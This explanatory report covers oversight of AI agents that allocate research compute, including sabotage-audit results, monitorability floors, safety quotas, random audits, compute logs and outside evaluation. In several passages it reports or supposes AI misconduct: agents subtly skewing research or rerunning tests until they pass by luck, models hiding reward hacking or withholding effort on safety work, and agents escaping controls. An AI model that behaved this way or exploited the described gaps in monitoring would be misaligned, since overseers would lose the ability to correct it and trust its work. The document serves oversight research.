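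Twenty-five people with varying experience carried out 104 audits of these 22 records. They had 90 minutes of working time for each audit and could read the final report, the code, a log of the work and two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI tools and run experiments with unlimited compute. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

The main measure was *AUROC*, the chance that a detector rates a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The human auditors scored 0.59, up from 0.51 half an hour into the audits. The extra hour may have helped slightly, but the change was well within the uncertainty.

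Auditors did worse at working out what was wrong. Counting each flaw once for every auditor who faced it, they had 155 chances to find one. They fully identified the flaw in 17 percent of these, partly identified it in 9 percent and missed it in the rest. Sixteen of the 33 flaws went undetected. Finding one flaw didn't reliably lead to the others. In one project, all five auditors at least partly identified a major flaw, but none found the other two.

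The best AI models did better, although they couldn't run experiments.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% |

People and models often found different flaws, so a combined audit would catch more than either alone. But when Shenoy and colleagues pooled every human and AI report, nobody had fully identified 13 of the flaws, including five major ones. Matching the pooled results would also require someone to pick the correct diagnosis out of many wrong ones, and auditors often gave their correct guesses low odds.

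Deliberate skewing is hard to detect partly because honest research is full of mistakes, dead ends and debatable choices. An auditor who finds a fault still has to decide whether it was deliberate. A surprising result is weak evidence of skewing, because honest results are often surprising. Before six of the honest investigations, researchers predicted the answers to the main questions and got only 40 percent fully right. Ten AI models did about as well.

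The saboteur had to attack every question, but a real one could wait for a good opportunity. To estimate the difference, Shenoy and colleagues used the saboteur's own ratings, made before any audit, of how easy each attack would be to catch. The attacks rated hardest to catch amounted to only two distinct ones, and no human or AI auditor even partly identified any of their flaws. Across all the rated attacks, people scored 25 percent on a measure that gave major flaws extra weight. Auditors were no less suspicious of the records with the hardest attacks, and the human AUROC was higher, at 0.75, though that figure is very uncertain with only two attacks. It suggests that auditors may sense a problem in a project without being able to say what needs fixing.

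### When sabotage is rare

About half the records in the experiment were sabotaged. In a real company the share would presumably be far smaller, so an equally accurate auditor's suspicions would more often be false alarms.

Auditors put the chance of sabotage at 50 percent or more in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records (55 percent) and in 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (35 percent). If a company audited 10,000 projects, 1 percent of which contained sabotage, auditors with the same rates would flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged projects and about 3,400 of the 9,900 honest ones.

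| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Honest | 3,435 | 6,465 | 9,900 |

Only 55 of the 3,490 flagged projects involve sabotage, so a flag raises the probability of sabotage from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. For half the flags to be right, auditors would have to flag only about 0.6 percent of honest projects, instead of 35 percent, while still catching as much sabotage.

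Real auditors who expected sabotage to be rare would probably raise fewer flags, so this calculation is only an illustration. But stricter flagging also misses more sabotage. In the experiment, with a threshold of 54 percent, auditors still flagged 31 percent of honest records and caught only 51 percent of sabotaged ones. A company could use flags to decide which projects to look at again, but a flag alone wouldn't justify an accusation.

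### How far the audit result carries

One person produced all 12 sabotaged projects, and that person's habits may not resemble an AI model's. The 95 percent interval for the human AUROC is 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors could have been no better than chance or moderately good. The best models' lead over people is also uncertain, because the intervals for the difference include zero.

Knowing the honest result gave the expert saboteur an advantage an AI agent might not have. For ten of the sabotaged projects, the expert wrote down plans before seeing the honest result. In five of them the expert later abandoned the leading idea, and in three the expert kept none of the planned ideas. An agent facing a new question would have to guess which conclusion it needed to change. But the expert had to attack even when no subtle attack was available, which probably made some flaws easier to find.

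The AI auditors might also score higher if they could run experiments, and people with more experience of safety research might score higher than this group did. Shenoy and colleagues present their figures as a calibration point for one procedure, not as a limit on what auditors can achieve.

### Sound projects in a skewed programme

The auditors in this experiment judged one project at a time. Their instructions said that the choice of research question did not count as sabotage, and other people had already set the questions and budgets that an allocator would decide. If an agent gave a promising research direction too little compute, each project it did fund could still have a sensible design, correct code and an accurate report, and an auditor would be right to clear them all. The fault would lie in which evidence existed, as it does with a persuader who reports only true results.

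Skewing the allocation of compute may also require less foresight than reversing the conclusion of a single experiment. To reverse a conclusion, it helps to know how the experiment would otherwise turn out, and both people and models predict that poorly. To hold back a research direction, an allocator only has to give it fewer trials, which lowers its chance of success whatever the individual results would have been.

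A small tilt would be hard to detect even in the full record of decisions. Suppose a reviewer knows that two directions deserve equal shares of trials, but an agent assigns each new trial to the first with 55 percent probability. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the reviewer would need about 780 independent decisions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the tilt. Detection would be harder in practice, since nobody knows the right shares and an agent's decisions depend on earlier results. Checking a sample of finished projects more carefully wouldn't solve this, because the sample can't include experiments that never ran.

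The experiment on AI judges suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give an agent the same proposals twice, with identical costs and chances of success, and change only what each research direction would mean for future models. In one version, success in direction A would make later models easier for people to correct, and in the other, success in direction B would. If the agent gave a direction more or less compute when it had that description, its choices would depend on something other than scientific merit. The agent might recognise the test, as models increasingly do, so finding no change would be weaker evidence than finding one. None of the sabotage studies described here has tried this with a compute budget.

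## Limits, records and outside checks on the allocator

Some safeguards apply before any experiment starts. People can restrict which experiments the allocator may choose and keep some compute out of its control.

### A minimum standard for monitorability

The simplest restriction is a floor. The allocator still looks for the highest score, but only among methods whose models people can monitor well enough:

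maximise S(x) subject to M(x) ≥ m

Here x is a candidate method, S(x) is its expected test score, M(x) is a measure of monitorability and m is the minimum. M(x) could be the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch when they read a model's reasoning.

If monitorability only earns a bonus, a large enough gain in test score can make up for any loss of it, but a floor prevents this. Suppose method A would raise the test score by 2.0 points and let reviewers catch 45 percent of planted mistakes, while method B would raise it by 1.7 points and let them catch 65 percent. With a bonus of 0.01 points for each percentage point caught, A gets 2.45 and B gets 2.35, so A is chosen. With a floor of 60 percent, A is ruled out, and the company gives up 0.3 points of test score by using B.

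However, a floor does not reward the allocator for staying far above it. A company that sets the floor at 60 percent when reviewers can catch 75 percent in its current model has allowed a 15-point decline. If methods that are harder to monitor also score better, the search will probably bring the catch rate most of the way down to 60 percent. A relative floor is weaker still, because a rule that lets each model be up to 5 points worse than its predecessor permits a fall of 25 points in five generations.

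An agent can also get a method over the floor without improving it, by repeating the test until the method passes by luck. Suppose reviewers would catch 55 percent of mistakes in the long run, the floor is 60 percent, and each test uses 100 planted mistakes. The method has an 18 percent chance of passing a single test, and an 87 percent chance of passing at least once if the agent may run the test ten times. Agents in InnovationEval reran training for lucky results in much the same way. Using 1,000 planted mistakes lowers the chance of passing a single test by luck to below 0.1 percent. But if each mistake takes a reviewer ten minutes, the test then takes 167 hours instead of 17.

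Training against the measure is harder to spot. In Google's small run, the model learned to leave more of its reward hacking unmentioned. Similarly, a method tuned to pass a monitorability test could produce models whose reasoning reveals the planted mistakes and little else. People can make such tuning harder by choosing the mistakes themselves, hiding them from the agent and allowing it only one attempt.

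A lab can run such a test on a few finalists but not on 500 small trials, and small models may not show the problem. The floor is therefore most useful just before a decision to scale up. At that point the lab needs a second finalist from a different research direction. Without one, it will be under strong pressure to lower the floor if the first finalist fails.

### A fixed share for safety work

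A floor doesn't provide compute for research that would make models easier to monitor. An allocator that ranks experiments by expected gain per unit of compute may keep postponing that research, so a company could reserve compute for it that the allocator can't reassign.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and it set up a team to do the work. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

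OpenAI's 20 percent promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute the company had secured by mid-2023. If a company's total compute quadruples, 20 percent of the old total is 5 percent of the new one. A useful commitment has to specify which total the percentage applies to, over what period, and who measures the compute.

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a short sample, and a single large training run could change the share a good deal. Anthropic also cautions, as IT之家 reports, that safety research usually needs less compute than training leading models, so the share doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety. For example, a team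 of 50 people reading transcripts all day would add very little to the share.

The figure also depends on what counts as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes public reporting of compute, counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. If a third of the compute that a company labels as safety work also made its models more capable, a reported 6 percent would become 4 percent under this definition. Under a looser definition, an agent with a quota to fill has an incentive to pick safety projects that also raise test scores, which may be good projects but are the ones that need a quota least.

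A quota also doesn't guarantee effort. OpenAI has documented models that quietly withheld help from safety research. If such a model spent the protected share of compute, that share would contribute less to safety research than its size suggests.

EconoTimes also gives a figure of about 12 percent for AI-driven research and development in the same week, but press accounts disagree about what it is a share of. If it is the share of research compute used in AI-led work, then agents directed about 12 percent of the compute in July, while Claude led 26 percent of tasks in August. That gap would be consistent with people keeping the largest runs for themselves.

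### Running some of what the allocator rejects

Neither a floor nor a quota shows whether the allocator is wrong about the experiments it turns down. A company can find out by running a few of them at random. Each rejected proposal i gets a known probability, pᵢ, of receiving a trial from a small reserve of compute. If yᵢ is the result of the trial, an unbiased estimate of the average value of all N rejected proposals is

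V = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum covers only the proposals that received a trial. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. A proposal with a 5 percent chance of a trial stands in for 20 like it, so its result counts 20 times.

The weights allow people to look harder where they are most worried. Suppose an agent rejects 200 proposals, of which 40 would make models easier to inspect. The company draws 10 of those 40 at random and 8 of the other 160, so the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.05. Three of the 10 trials succeed, and one of the 8. A plain count gives 4 successes in 18 trials, or 22 percent, but that over-represents the proposals the company chose to look at more closely. The weighted total is

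3/0.25 + 1/0.05 = 12 + 20 = 32

so the estimate is that 32 of the 200 rejected proposals, or 16 percent, would have succeeded.

With so few trials, the estimate of 32 is rough. Its standard error is about 20, mainly because one success among the ordinary proposals counts for 20. The company would need to pool many rounds before drawing conclusions. If the true success rates were 20 percent for the easy-to-inspect proposals and 10 percent for the others, it would take about 200 trials of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the opening example, 500 small trials used a twentieth of the compute of one large run, so 400 trials of that size would use about 4 percent. That is a modest amount of compute for learning that an agent underrates one kind of research, provided it had rated the two groups as equally promising.

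Unlike UCB1's bonus for uncertainty, the reserve uses a draw that doesn't depend on the allocator's scores. But a proposal that nobody wrote down still has zero probability of being drawn, and no weighting can recover it. An agent could also run the reserve's trials with little tuning to make its rejections look justified. It would help to use TasteVal's arrangement, in which a separate agent carries out each experiment without knowing who proposed it. And if the reserve covers only small trials, it will undervalue proposals that are slow to show results, just as the allocator does.

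### People set the type of experiment, agents fill it in

Companies can also divide the decision itself. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use that improves recommendation models. One agent plans experiments, and another codes and runs them over several rounds. In about 25 days, the system ran 636 experiments that changed a model, without a new human request for each one.

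The agents work with four types of experiment. "Reproduce" tests an idea from a published paper, "Follow-up" develops an earlier result, and "Composition" combines changes from separate experiments. "Diagnose" looks for the cause of a problem before anyone tries to fix it. A schedule designed by people assigns a type to the next experiment, and the planning agent chooses a specific candidate of that type.

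Yang and colleagues tested whether more complex scheduling improves efficiency by replaying a record of 473 past experiments in six settings under different rules for choosing the next one. Early results showed no consistent gain over a fixed rotation of experiment types, even when agents did the scheduling. If this holds elsewhere, a lab loses little by having people choose which experiment to run next. But a replay can only use experiments that were actually run, so it can't show what a different scheduler would have found by running others.

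The agents can't redefine what the model has to predict or change how the business collects its data, so they can't tilt results by choosing an easier measure. People approve changes to the agents' tools and standing instructions, and decide whether a model goes into use. Before each experiment runs, an independent AI reviewer checks whether the plan would answer the research question, but a well-designed experiment on an unimportant question would pass.

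Setting the slot types doesn't control the research direction either. An agent could fill every "Reproduce" slot with a method that makes models harder to inspect. To control the direction, a lab would need types that refer to oversight. For example, it could reserve every tenth slot for testing whether people can follow what the current best model is doing.

Of the system's 636 experiments, 560 beat the existing business model on AUROC, here a measure of how well a model ranks items. Each experiment's score comes from its best round, so some of these wins will be luck. Under a stricter test, an experiment must beat all the comparable work it built on. In the longest-running setting, 7 of 77 follow-ups and 5 of 120 compositions did so. An overseer who saw only the first figure would think almost all the agent's choices were good.

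### How much people can read

At that rate the system produces about 25 experiments a day. If a reviewer spent 90 minutes on each, as the auditors in the sabotage study did, reviewing them all would take about 38 hours of work a day, enough to occupy five full-time people for one research system.

Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026, according to IT之家. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Other monitors check finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and around 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers. At 90 minutes each, those 50 take 75 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take 150,000 hours a week, or 3,750 people working 40-hour weeks.

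This filtering makes sense for finding dangerous actions, such as an attempt to disable a safeguard. It is poorly suited to finding a bias in which research gets compute, because starting an approved experiment isn't dangerous. An agent could give one research direction 55 percent of the trials for a year without doing anything such a monitor would block. When managers approve plans they have no time to read, the agent in effect makes the decisions, even though the managers keep formal authority.

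Random audits don't rely on a monitor to decide what people read. Suppose an agent has skewed 5 percent of its experiments and reviewers draw 20 at random. The chance that at least one skewed experiment is in the sample is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Reviewers also have to recognise it. If they manage this 17 percent of the time, the rate at which auditors in the sabotage study fully identified a flaw, each audit has a 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085 chance of catching something. The chance of at least one catch in 20 audits is then

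1 − 0.9915²⁰ = 0.16

| Audits | Hours at 90 minutes each | Sample includes a skewed experiment | Reviewers recognise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 64% | 16% |
| 50 | 75 | 92% | 35% |
| 100 | 150 | 99% | 57% |
| 200 | 300 | over 99.9% | 82% |

Three hundred hours isn't much for a large company, so random audits could eventually catch an agent that keeps skewing its work, but by then the agent may have helped to build its successor. False alarms would also take up reviewers' time. At the rate in the sabotage study, they would suspect about seven of the 19 honest experiments in a typical sample of 20. Better detection helps about as much as more audits. If reviewers recognised 34 percent of skewed experiments, the chance of a catch in 20 audits would rise to 29 percent, the same as with 40 audits at the old detection rate.

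A company could audit decisions as well as experiments. It would draw pairs of proposals from the agent's records, one accepted and one rejected, and ask a reviewer to choose between them without knowing what the agent chose. Reviewers will often disagree with the agent for good reasons, but the agent's choices in those cases should not lean towards opaque methods. If each comparison took ten minutes, reviewing the 780 decisions needed to detect a 55 percent tilt would take 130 hours.

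### Records of who started each run

All of these checks depend on records, and compute records are the easiest to keep because every run has to use a chip. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log each job with its chip hours, code, data and owner. For research jobs, the log would also identify the agent that started the job and any jobs or agents that the job started. Adding up the chip hours by who or what started the work would show how much research compute agents control, which Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed.

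An AI company could publish how it divided its compute, perhaps every two weeks, along with short descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities research. These projects would be drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, and an outside auditor would verify what the company published. Disguising a large capabilities project as safety work would be risky, because projects that use more compute are more likely to be drawn.

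Dean and Larsen consider this basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a company under pressure could misclassify research or use outside compute. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the error could exceed all the research without capability benefits in their invented example of a disclosure, which takes 4 percent. Such a system would be better at checking a limit on capabilities research than at checking a small share reserved for safety. It also would not record experiments that never ran, so a lab would need to log rejected proposals separately.

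*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out safeguards that 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government broadly agreed on at a two-day workshop. One is that developers should be able to detect agents that egregiously misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Its suggested tools include limits on the compute available to each experiment. Such limits reduce the damage from any one bad decision, but an agent can still pursue a hard-to-oversee direction through many small, authorised trials.

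Another of their recommendations, which applies more directly to allocation, is that developers should themselves understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A lab whose agents both plan and evaluate experiments for the next model would meet that standard only if people worked through the safety-critical evidence.

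Clymer and colleagues say these safeguards should be in place by the time agents automate most internal research. By their definition, a lab reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. No lab will test this by doing either, so a lab could pass the point without admitting it or even knowing.

### Evaluators inside the company

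A company that keeps good records may still describe them favourably. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

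Later in the year Anthropic gave METR much closer access. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

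The access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August report, the company wrote that the speedup from AI had not yet reached a factor of 2. In a private version, it called a speedup above 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was arguably accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

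Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more guarded. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

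Readers have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material includes an analysis of what might slow AI research down. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that the report required them.

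METR's assessment covered the speed of research rather than its direction, but its terms suggest how an outside check on allocation would work. The research directions a lab has funded or dropped are some of the most valuable information a competitor could get, so the lab would probably want to redact them. An evaluator could avoid part of the problem by agreeing in advance to publish a few answers that don't name any method. For example, it could state whether the share of compute going to hard-to-oversee directions had risen since the last assessment, and whether people or agents had made that decision. The public would still have to trust the evaluator's answers, but wouldn't have to rely on the company's own account.

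### Measurements, proposals and laws

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements that companies and outsiders could track. Their main concern is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, since agents produce more experiments to review and leave researchers with less hands-on knowledge. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and people tolerate constant monitoring of software much better than of colleagues.

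Several of the measurements would help with overseeing allocators. A list of agents' permissions would show whether they can move compute between projects or only within one. A count of high-stakes decisions that involve AI would show whether agents influence which projects continue. Chan and colleagues consider these two among the easiest measurements for a company to start with. Reviewing past work to learn how often oversight caught errors would reveal more about the gap itself, but it takes the most work. For sensitive figures, such as how a company distributes its compute, they suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

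The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would leave more of this to companies. It urges them to publish figures including how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people, and how often people review each type of task. It opposes a legal duty to publish such figures and would mandate disclosure only of information about risk management. Companies have commercial reasons to withhold these figures, so voluntary disclosure is likely to be fullest from the companies whose figures raise the fewest concerns.

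IFP's proposal also comes closer than the others to addressing the choice of research direction. IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, develop guidelines on the human oversight that automated research requires and on how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. The guidelines would also identify which routes to greater capability pose less risk. For example, a guideline recommending readable reasoning over internal memory would give a company's leaders a reason to set a floor, and outsiders could compare the company's choices with it. IFP intends the guidelines as a plan for a period of very rapid progress and doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them now.

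US law only partly covers the internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use internally. According to IFP, neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped their controls and attacked other companies' systems. SB 53 also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a catastrophic danger. That could help if a researcher noticed an agent allocating compute in a worrying way, but a gradual shift made up of reasonable decisions is hard to present as a catastrophic danger.

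Congress was considering broader rules in August 2026. The FRONTIER Act would make developers explain how they use risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model internally, report confidentially on catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Both bills would give the government more information about what models can do and about accidents, but neither, as IFP summarises them, addresses who decides which experiments run.

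### A delay before new models do research

Anthropic has adopted one rule that limits which models can act as allocator. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule in an essay that also asks for new legislation, including compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and calls it far too small. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such measures as first steps and rejects an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable.

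In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the delay throughout the automation of AI research, full automation would arrive about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that sets the delay at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone full automation by about two months. Both estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland supports the idea but would make the delay longer.

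For oversight of allocation, what people do during the two-week delay matters more than how much it slows research. Meanwhile, an older and better-understood model stays in charge of any compute that agents control. Evaluators could use the time to give the new model thousands of simulated allocation decisions, including matched pairs that differ only in their consequences for future models. Running 780 such decisions would take hours, whereas collecting as many from real research could take months.

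The delay applies only to research on capabilities, so a new model can start on safety research at once. The exemption is understandable because safety researchers want the best tools as soon as possible. But some models have already held back effort on safety research or refused to help with it, and a new model with similar tendencies could influence which safety questions get compute before anyone had tested it as an allocator. The commitment, as Häggström quotes it, sets a waiting period but doesn't require the model to pass a test before the period ends.
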